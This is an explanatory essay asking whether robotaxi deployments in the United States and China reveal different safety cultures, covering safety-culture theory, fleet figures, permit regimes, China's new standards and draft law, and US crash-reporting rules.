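# Do US and Chinese deployments of autonomous vehicles reveal different safety cultures?

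## What is a safety culture, and what is being compared?

A robotaxi is a taxi that uses computers, cameras and other sensors to drive itself within its service area, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. The United States and China run the world's largest fleets. The main American operators are Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and the main Chinese ones are Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Robotaxis have had serious public failures in both countries, and companies and officials have differed in what they disclosed, how quickly, and whether they took cars off the road. These choices reflect what is usually called "safety culture", the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger, especially when safety is expensive or embarrassing.

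The comparison also matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and governments in both countries make claims about the safety of these models, and outsiders can check few of them. Robotaxi failures are easier to observe because they happen on public streets, where bystanders can film them. Some analysts think a serious AI accident is more likely to come from China, while others point to the country's safety record in aviation. If robotaxi companies' habits of candour or concealment reflect a national culture, they may be some guide to how that country's AI developers will behave. But if those habits come from traffic law or one company's management, they are a poor guide, and a government that relied on them could trust claims it should doubt or refuse an agreement that the other side would have kept.

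### Where the idea comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster but left it undefined for several years. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), generally known as INSAG-4, defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

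On this definition, a safety culture consists of the framework of policies, resources and clear responsibilities that managers build, and how well staff respond to it. The group also put legislation at the top of its scheme and wrote that governments foster "national climates" in which people attend to safety every day. On this view law helps produce the culture, which makes it harder to ask whether culture or law explains a difference between two countries.

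In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason divides safety culture into parts that are easier to look for. A safe culture, he argues, is in practice an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current human and technical weaknesses. Well-defended systems have too few accidents for people to learn this from accidents alone, so they depend on reports of small mishaps and near misses. This requires a reporting culture, in which people report their errors and near misses to someone who can use the information. People will do so only if they trust the response, so a reporting culture requires a just culture, in which everyone knows which conduct deserves punishment and which does not.

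Reason explains just punishment through the example of three aircraft technicians, building on a case from the safety consultant David Marx. All three inspect a fuselage at night and miss a dangerous crack. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required. The second walked underneath with a torch to save effort. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, no lights were available and the aircraft was about to leave. Reason blames the second technician. He places most of the responsibility for the third case on the company, which had not provided working equipment. If an airline punished all three alike, its technicians would probably report very few missed cracks.

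Sophia's *Elements of a safety culture*, a tutorial aimed at health care, lists the two remaining parts of Reason's scheme, a flexible culture and a learning culture. In a flexible culture, authority in an emergency passes to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and then makes changes.

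Most of these parts were missing at Chernobyl. Soviet authorities released no information about nuclear incidents, even to people in the industry who needed it. Reason quotes the nuclear engineer Medvedev, who described a "conspiracy of silence" in which, over 35 years, staff at one station never heard about accidents at another and so could not learn from them. Chernobyl's operating staff had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid, and on the night of the explosion they disabled one safety system after another to try to complete a test. However, Reason also reports that many other power stations had declined a proposal for the same kind of test because of the risks. Those stations presumably worked under the same secrecy and the same laws, so their refusals count against a purely national explanation.

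### Why conduct has to be the evidence

Outsiders cannot observe an organisation's attitudes directly, and its own statements about them are weak evidence. INSAG expected every reader of its report to answer, "But this is what we do already". It proposed judging intangible attitudes by the tangible conduct they lead to. The organisational scholar Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, similarly advised looking for places where an organisation's behaviour conflicts with its professed values, then asking what drives that behaviour.

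A display of diligence can even do harm. Reason describes the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s, when captains earned promotion mainly by keeping their ships gleaming. Crews filed and rubbed the watertight doors until they shone but no longer kept out water.

An inspector inside a nuclear plant can interview staff at every level, and INSAG-4 includes questions for the purpose. The public has no such access to Waymo or to Baidu, the Chinese technology company behind Apollo Go. It can see what a company and the officials responsible for it do when something goes wrong. Six signs follow fairly directly from the work of INSAG and Reason:

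- What the company or agency discloses unprompted. An admission that no law, leak or bystander's video forced is the best evidence of a reporting culture.
- How fast it discloses. A delay of weeks leaves other cars running with the same fault.
- To whom it discloses: the regulator, the police, investors, the injured person or the public.
- Whether it publishes causes. "A system fault" confirms an event and gives nobody anything to learn from.
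- Whether operations stop while the cause is unknown. INSAG-4 calls for safety to override production when necessary, and a halted fleet earns nothing.
- Whether the lessons spread to rivals, whose cars may share the weakness. This is the step whose absence Medvedev described.

The signs extend the original idea somewhat. INSAG and Reason wrote mainly about individuals who report to their employers, whereas most of the evidence on robotaxis concerns companies that report to regulators and the public. The extension seems reasonable because the incentives are similar. INSAG warned managers against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors, and a regulator that punished an honest admission as severely as a cover-up would give companies the same reason to conceal theirs.

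Law is a more serious complication. Filing a crash report because a regulator requires it shows compliance, which has some value but reveals little about a company's habits. A company reveals more when it does more or less than the rules require, or when it behaves differently under two countries' rules.

Openness is also distinct from safety. Dekker and Laursen saw little empirical basis for linking the amount of reporting to the quality of the learning that follows. They also pointed out that very safe systems have too few serious incidents for anyone to demonstrate learning by counting them. A candid operator may therefore look worse than a silent one only because people know more about it. The six signs are a better measure of how an organisation handles danger than of how much danger its cars create.

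### What the cars can do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and China's national standard uses a very similar scale. Two of the levels matter most for this comparison.

At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must keep watching the road. Suppose a driver on a motorway has switched it on, and a mattress falls from the van ahead. The car may not brake, and the driver is still responsible for noticing the mattress and avoiding it. If the driver is looking at a phone, no one is watching the road.

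At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city or certain kinds of weather, without needing a human to take over. If a robotaxi carrying a passenger in the back seat comes upon the same mattress, it has to detect it, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and carry out the decision alone. The hardware and software that do this are called the automated driving system. In this example, they are the cameras that detect the mattress, the computer that plans a path around it, and the controls that turn the wheels.

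If the robotaxi strikes the mattress and loses a sensor, it may be unable to finish its trip. It should then reach a minimal risk condition, which means a stable, stopped state. Ideally it pulls over to the kerb and switches on its hazard lights. A car that cannot get that far may stop in its lane, which is also stable but could endanger everyone behind it.

The distinction between supervised and driverless travel also affects nearly every published figure. Developers often run a Level 4 system with an employee on board who can intervene, which makes the travel supervised. It is driverless only when nobody in the car is responsible for intervening. A million supervised kilometres are much weaker evidence about a system than a million driverless ones.

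### Who the operators are and how large they have grown

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It does not disclose exact fleet sizes, as Herger (2026) noted in *4 Million Trips Per Month* when relaying Bloomberg's estimates. A recall revealed a precise number when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In US law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice and repair of a safety defect, and the repair may be only a software update. A month before that report, DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, had put the fleet at about 4,000 and described a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly by $5 billion of new debt.

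*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026; Herger, writing a day earlier, counted 13 metropolitan areas. The company adds about 50 million autonomous miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used ride data from California's utilities regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, and found that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger.

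Tesla and Zoox are newer to the robotaxi business. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat, so its early mileage was supervised. Tesla also sells Level 2 driver assistance to ordinary motorists, and that system's record is easy to confuse with the robotaxi record. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel.

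Apollo Go is the best known of the Chinese services. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's third-quarter results for the news site DoNews, gives the service's driving distances and number of cities but not its fleet size. It also repeats the company's statement that it has an excellent safety record, without crash figures to support it.

Pony.ai and WeRide are independent companies, and both publish fleet counts in their unaudited third-quarter results. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) also sets a target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year. WeRide's counts come from its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). These counts go out of date quickly. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), a business article from November, used a July count of just over 1,800 vehicles for WeRide, but the company had more than 2,300 robotaxis by the end of October.

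WeRide is also unusual because more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue comes from outside China. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), a news report on the same results, lists robotaxi services in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore. Because WeRide is a Chinese company that answers to several foreign regulators, its record could show whether its conduct changes with the rules.

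| Operator | Robotaxis | Places | Distance or rides | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026) | 14 US cities (September 2026) | About 50 million miles, or 80 million km, a quarter (October 2026) | Rivers, Compton, El Español |
| Apollo Go | Not given | 30 cities (October 2026) | About 34 million km in July–September 2026; over 390 million km in total by 31 October | 杨 |
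| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September 2026) | Target of 20 cities by the end of 2026 | Over 200,000 km in Zagreb, April–October 2026 | Pony AI |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October 2026), about 600 of them in the Middle East | Business of all kinds in 13 countries | 21 rides a day per car in China, July–September 2026 | WeRide, 凤凰网 |

Pony.ai and WeRide together have more than 5,000 robotaxis worldwide, somewhat more than Waymo, even without counting Apollo Go. Waymo appears to cover more than twice Apollo Go's distance each quarter, but that comparison is shaky because Apollo Go's figure is for "autonomous" kilometres, with no separate figure for the driverless share. Waymo's 50 million miles are probably all driverless, since Waymo counts driverless miles in its safety reports, although El Español also calls them "autonomous".

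Pony.ai's distance in Zagreb clearly includes travel from before its cars there were driverless. The company counts from April 2026, when its ride-hailing service began there, but it did not start driverless trials with invited passengers until September. Apollo Go's count of 30 cities probably includes places where the public cannot yet hail a car. In London it was still testing on open roads in the third quarter, and in Hong Kong it was testing driverless cars on the airport island. WeRide's larger fleet figure, about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles, covers other automated vehicles as well as robotaxis.

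The figures also become public in different ways. Waymo's exact fleet size came out in a safety recall, and its California ride figures came from a state regulator. The Chinese figures come from results that the companies prepare for shareholders. Pony.ai and WeRide are listed in New York and Hong Kong, and both published their results under the securities rules of both places. Part of what outsiders know about the size of China's robotaxi fleets is therefore public because of foreign financial law, and is little evidence of how willing the companies would be to volunteer bad news.

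## Who decides whether a driverless car may run, and who can stop it?

Suppose a company has fitted an ordinary electric car with an automated driving system and wants to sell rides with nobody at the wheel. In San Francisco, it needs permits from two state agencies. In Austin, it needs one state authorisation, based largely on the company's own written assurances. In Wuhan or Shenzhen, it needs a series of city permits under rules from national ministries. A fair comparison of the companies has to start with these requirements.

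### Federal checks in the United States

In the United States, a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can carry passengers without federal approval or any federal examination of its driving system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lamps and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and checks compliance later. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that every vehicle on public roads must meet the standards unless NHTSA grants an exemption. A robotaxi with conventional controls and mirrors can meet all of them, and none tests how well a computer drives.

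NHTSA's main powers apply once a car is on the road. The agency collects crash reports from operators, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall, but manufacturers usually file recalls themselves, often under pressure from the agency. A recall does not always take the fleet off the road, because the operator may be able to update the software remotely and keep the cars in service.

The agency can also press companies informally. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless cars that got in the way of police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Morrison threatened to use the agency's full enforcement powers if the problems continued.

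The route is different for a car without a steering wheel. Zoox certified that its own vehicle met safety standards, but NHTSA disagreed. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards required hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstrations, the first under its exemption programme for an American-built vehicle (Gullapalli, 2025, *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles*). The exemption covered only vehicles on an agreed list, and NHTSA's conditions ruled out paid rides.

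To charge fares, Zoox needed a second kind of exemption, under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. Part 555 lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*. The agency asked for public comments in March 2026 and granted the exemption at the end of July. NHTSA (2026) found that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, and waived parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where its vehicles run. Morrison told Reuters that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

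The notice also provides for "Operational Authorizations", permissions that NHTSA can update and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. These come close to a federal licence to drive. Robotaxis that keep an unused steering wheel get no such supervision, even though they depend on the same kind of computer as those without one. NHTSA appears to be using a procedure for unusual equipment to oversee the driving system, which its equipment standards do not cover.

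### California and Texas

Most of the permission to run a driverless car comes from the states, which license drivers and register vehicles. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. InsideEVs pointed out that Zoox would need permits from both agencies to run a paid service in the state, whatever NHTSA had granted.

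The imaginary car would have to be tested with a safety driver on board, then without a driver, before it could qualify for deployment. Under rules that California approved on 28 April 2026, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). A heavy vehicle must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. The company must also tell emergency crews how to deal with the car and move it off the road, and must support their training (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The California DMV calls the rules the most comprehensive in the nation in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

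A driverless car that makes an illegal turn has no driver to ticket, so since 1 July 2026 the same rules have let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. For this purpose California treats a company that installs the driving system as a manufacturer, so a notice about a Waymo car goes to Waymo, not the company that built the body. The DMV can then order a fix, or restrict, suspend or revoke the permit, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *California Lets Police Cite AV Manufacturers for Driverless Car Violations*. A restriction can be narrow, such as barring a company's cars from freeways but not from city streets.

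Cities in California cannot veto driverless services. San Francisco's officials objected in 2023 when Waymo and its rival Cruise sought to run paid driverless services around the clock, but the CPUC approved both requests by three votes to one.

Texas required much less. A 2017 state law allowed driverless cars that had insurance, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law, and it barred cities from adding rules. The legislature tightened this in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. To get it, the company mainly has to declare that its vehicles meet listed requirements, including that they can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. There is no minimum test distance. The department can suspend or revoke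 the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

Washington, DC, does not allow cars to operate without a driver, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The city's council held a hearing in July 2026 on a bill that would create permits, cap the number of vehicles and tax them by the mile.

### The unfinished national rules

Federal officials want to replace this patchwork but have not yet done so. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, had directed it to take five steps, which it listed in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*:

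- Let Zoox deploy commercially.
- Speed up the first performance standards for automated driving, through a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International.
- Make vehicles built before an exemption eligible for it.
- Simplify applications for Part 555 exemptions.
- Seek public comment on new safety guidance, the first update since 2017.

The performance standards matter most because they would be the first federal rules on how well the car itself drives, but they are still some way off. A national strategy followed on 3 September, and Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, notes that it creates no binding obligations. The strategy commits NHTSA to preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for views before the agency proposes a rule. Morrison told Reuters he expected the first standards by the end of the Trump administration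 in January 2029. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the consortium should not substitute for binding federal rules.

Removing old requirements is going faster. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a physical brake pedal in fully autonomous vehicles, and that it was drafting similar changes for wipers and gear selectors. These rules may well be pointless in a car that no human drives. But a manufacturer could be free of the old standards years before it has to meet a new one.

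Congress has not filled the gap either. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would prevent states and cities from banning driverless passenger cars, but a House committee left it out of the large transport bill it passed in the spring. The Eno Center for Transportation thought the act unlikely to pass in the current session, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses. In late July Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with emergency crews. It would turn the requests in Morrison's letter into duties with deadlines and civil penalties (Holland & Knight, 2026). The September strategy does not propose to change the current division of labour.

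### Ministries and pilot cities in China

Carmakers in China cannot sell a new model until the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves it; they cannot certify it themselves. MIIT has moved slowly on automated driving and gave conditional approval to only two models in 2025, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026). Both were Level 3, which falls between driver assistance and a robotaxi. A Level 3 car drives itself in set conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when alerted.

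Robotaxis reached the streets through city pilots instead. In 2021, MIIT, the Ministry of Transport and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued national rules for these trials, and city governments applied them. A car first has to pass tests on a closed track. The city then approves road tests with a safety operator on board, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates. Under the 2021 rules, the car could begin to carry passengers on a trial basis after 240 hours or 1,000 km of road testing in the area, provided it had broken no traffic laws and caused no crash. In later stages, the safety operator typically moves from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and then out of the car. The company needs further permission to charge fares. A permit covers particular cars and roads, and the company has to apply again in each new city.

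Several cities have put their own versions into local law. Shenzhen's, in force since August 2022, confines cars without a driver to roads that the traffic police designate. If such a car causes a crash, its owner or manager pays the victim first and can then seek the money from the manufacturer. Wuhan's came into force in March 2025 and Beijing's a month later. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that the lack of a national law has made responsibility for crashes inconsistent and rules on public roads hard to enforce.

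City authorities can suspend the permits they issue, and the police control the plates. National officials can also act through the cities, as they did with the 2026 freeze on new permits.

### What China's new standard requires

On 4 August 2026 MIIT released China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 but not automated parking, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and must manage safety from design to the end of the vehicle's service. At Level 3 the car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over.

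The company must be able to document all this. 第一财经's *道交法修订草案新增自动驾驶汽车专章规定* (2026), a business-news page, links to a report that the standard has a 17-page annex on the safety file, the manufacturer's record of its evidence. Manuals, websites and in-car displays must also explain the system's limits and the user's responsibilities to buyers.

The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an AFP report, describes two further requirements, a compulsory override for switching the system off and safe procedures for turning it on and off. It also gives MIIT's central demand, that an automated system be as safe as human drivers.

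That demand is hard to test. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, the probability of no deaths in *n* million miles would be e^(−0.012*n*), which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles, or 400 million km. A company would therefore need to drive roughly that far without a death before it could say, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. At its present pace, Waymo would take over a year to cover that distance. Apollo Go's entire recorded total, some of it probably supervised, is slightly less than 400 million km.

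California's 50,000 miles per phase is tiny by comparison. Human drivers would be expected to cause 0.0006 deaths over that distance. Tests of this length can reveal a car that makes frequent mistakes, and less serious crashes are common enough to compare the car with human drivers much sooner. But no regulator can use road tests before launch to show that a car is as safe as a human driver on fatal crashes. Officials have to rely on simulations and the manufacturer's argument, then monitor the cars in service.

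It also matters which human driver the car has to match. The average for human drivers includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a system could beat that average and still hit a child whom an attentive driver would have avoided.

### The draft traffic law

China's Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2004 and assumes that every car has a driver. On 25 August 2026 the government submitted a revision to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, with a separate chapter on automated vehicles. The Beijing News article *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (吴, 2026) reports that an automated vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and then be registered, before it could use public roads. The manufacturer or importer would have to make sure that the system could not switch on outside the conditions it was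 designed for.

If the car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible. A company that claimed the system was unrelated to the violation would have to prove it. After a crash, the police could obtain the vehicle's data, but a qualified institution would have to carry out any technical examination. A car using only driver assistance would be treated as an ordinary car, so the human would remain responsible.

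The provision on manufacturers' responsibility concerns traffic violations, but some coverage overstated it. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026), for example, reported that the manufacturer would be responsible for an accident. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the manufacturer faces the penalty for running the light, but other laws largely determine the cyclist's compensation. Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

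Zheng also worried that a carmaker could tamper with a system after a crash to escape blame, and wanted clearer rules on how long companies must keep data. An expert quoted by Yicai Global said the draft does not settle who is responsible when a system disengages moments before impact. That matters most for cars with a human in the driver's seat, since a robotaxi has nobody to hand control to. The difficulty with robotaxis is that the draft places responsibility on whoever makes or imports the vehicle, but operators such as Pony.ai run cars that established carmakers build with them. Unless later rules treat the operator as a manufacturer, as California does, a penalty could go to a company that neither wrote the driving software nor runs the fleet.

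The legislature published the draft on 28 August for 30 days of comment, according to 紫牛新闻's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). The draft then needs further readings and the votes of more than half of the Standing Committee, according to 财新网's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实* (2026).

### Does China approve first and the United States correct later?

This common summary is accurate for ordinary car models but much less so for robotaxis. An ordinary model needs MIIT's approval in China but only the manufacturer's certificate in the United States. According to Fischer, the American government wants other countries to recognise self-certification.

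| | California | Texas | Chinese pilot cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests, with a person on board | DMV permit | No state permit | City permit and temporary police plates |
| Minimum testing | 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in each phase | None | 1,000 km or 240 hours before carrying passengers (2021 national rules) |
| Paid driverless rides | DMV and CPUC permits | Texas DMV authorisation | City permit for commercial service |
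| Who can withdraw permission | DMV or CPUC | Texas DMV | City authorities and police |

California approves driverless cars in stages before they may run. Its written rules require far more test driving than China's 2021 rules did, although Chinese cities could ask for more than the minimum. China let thousands of robotaxis onto its streets before it had a mandatory national standard for how they drive. It also corrects problems after vehicles are on the road. In February 2026, the carmaker Nio recalled more than 245,000 vehicles over a software problem, according to a headline from Yicai Global.

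The two countries' plans are also converging. Under China's safety file, the manufacturer assembles the evidence for its own system. The SELF DRIVE Act would similarly have the company write a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicle is safe enough.

A more useful distinction than country is how much an official must prove to stop a fleet. To force a recall on an unwilling company, NHTSA must establish a safety defect and be ready to defend that finding in court. An agency that issued a permit, whether in Sacramento or Wuhan, can usually act sooner and on less evidence. Operators that depend on permits therefore have a strong reason to keep officials informed and content. They have less reason to inform the public, and may have some reason not to, because a public scandal makes it harder for a friendly official to leave the permit in place.

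### Are the regulators independent of the industry's promoters?

An official who is supposed to help the driverless car industry grow may hesitate to stop its cars. The nuclear industry learned to treat this kind of conflict of interest as a safety problem. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which both the United States and China have joined, requires countries to effectively separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Neither country fully applies that principle to driverless cars.

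NHTSA belongs to the Department of Transportation, which openly promotes American innovation as well as safety. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists both among the strategy's four objectives and presents the strategy as a plan to secure American leadership. The Zoox exemption raises a more specific concern. When NHTSA (2026) opened the application for comment, it promised a decision on the merits. Four months later, it announced the approval as the first of five policy changes that the Secretary had directed it to make. This suggests that a refusal would have been awkward, though it does not prove that politics decided the case, and the conditions on Zoox are substantial.

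California's agencies are more detached from the car industry, since neither is responsible for developing it, but they still have some ties to it. One of the three commissioners who voted for Cruise and Waymo in 2023 had worked as a lawyer for Cruise.

In China, some of the same institutions both promote and regulate the industry. MIIT, the ministry for industrial development, also decides which vehicles may enter the market. *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, presented the draft traffic law as balancing road safety against the growth of the automated-vehicle and electric-bicycle industries. Wuhan's local law is, by its title, a regulation to promote the development of intelligent connected vehicles. The city governments of Beijing and Guangzhou also have a financial stake, because they own the carmakers BAIC and GAC respectively, which both build robotaxis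 with Pony.ai.

Both countries have some officials with less reason to be lenient. In China these are mainly the traffic police, who deal with crashes and blocked roads and answer to a ministry that isn't responsible for developing the industry. But they share decisions with city governments that want the investment. American regulators face more pressure from outside. A state can refuse what the federal government favours, and opponents can sue. In the summer of 2026, the Teamsters union sued the California DMV, arguing that it had not properly analysed the economic and human costs of allowing driverless trucks.

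## What can an outsider learn about crashes in each country?

Lawsuits and political pressure work only when people outside the industry can find out what its cars do. In the United States, anyone can download a federal file of robotaxi crashes, which NHTSA updates every month. China publishes no equivalent, yet Chinese officials can receive more data from each robotaxi than NHTSA does. Because a company can share data with the state without sharing it with the public, this comparison treats the two kinds of disclosure separately.

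### The federal crash file

NHTSA collects the reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, which include carmakers, developers of driving systems and robotaxi operators. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme, puts their number at 106 as of May 2026. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a handover to a human ten seconds before a crash doesn't exempt the company from reporting it.

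The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- Companies have five days to report a death, an injury that sends someone to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow truck.
- Other crashes involving an automated driving system go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company has to report only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

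NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash broadly. Suppose a robotaxi brakes for no good reason, and the van behind it swerves and hits a cyclist. The robotaxi's operator must report the crash if anyone alleges that the braking contributed, even though the robotaxi touched nothing. The reporting period begins when the operator hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not yet investigated. The operator can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

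With penalties that large, a prompt report is mainly evidence of compliance. The order is still valuable to outsiders because it leaves companies little room to decide which crashes to report.

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed some reporting duties. It removed a one-day deadline for some reports, and companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. Many minor collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi no longer have to be reported either. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected most to a change that means driver-assistance crashes no longer have to be reported solely because the car needs a tow. NHTSA estimates that the scheme now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Much of the saving comes from cutting duplicate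 and empty reports, but the amendment can also exclude crashes serious enough to disable a car.

The federal scheme has never covered near misses, such as a robotaxi stopping just short of a child. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, it rejected adding near misses because of the extra work for companies. Reason thought these were the events a safe organisation most needed to hear about.

The reporting scheme's future is not entirely secure. Before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, one of his transition teams recommended abolishing it, according to a Reuters report cited by Consumer Reports. NHTSA kept it, and the amended order runs for three years from April 2025. The White House budget office must separately approve the request for information, and without that approval federal law does not oblige anyone to answer. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the office to reinstate its approval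 for three years, with no change to the reporting duties.

NHTSA also wants to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which a later administration would find harder to drop. It had planned to propose one in November 2025, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. Six months later, the renewal notice still described the rule as a plan.

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report to the state any crash that causes an injury or any amount of property damage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The California DMV posts the reports online, so a crash too minor for the federal data may still appear there.

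### What the American records leave out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Throughout 2025, Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin. A reader could learn that a Tesla had hit a fixed object in a certain month, but not what maneuver the car had been making. Waymo generally left its accounts readable. Both companies filed under the same order and could request the same confidentiality, so the difference reflects company choice.

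Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. The written account is usually the only part of an entry that rivals can learn from. NHTSA also removes the day of the month and part of the vehicle's identification number, which makes it harder to match an entry with a news report or a bystander's video.

The lack of mileage data is a bigger obstacle to comparing companies. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. IIHS examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 89 crashes involving Waymo that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Those counts don't show which company's cars crashed most often per mile. IIHS could calculate a rate only for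 Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage.

NHTSA has declined to require mileage, because it designed the file as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with automation on. In April 2026, NTSB (2026) told NHTSA that it had closed the request and rated NHTSA's response unacceptable. California partly fills the gap, since its utilities regulator collects the ride data that Hubbard used to calculate how far Waymo's cars travel empty.

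Waymo deserves credit for publishing its mileage, but the figures also make it look good. A company with a worse record would have more to lose by doing the same. Continuing to publish through a bad year would be stronger evidence of a reporting culture.

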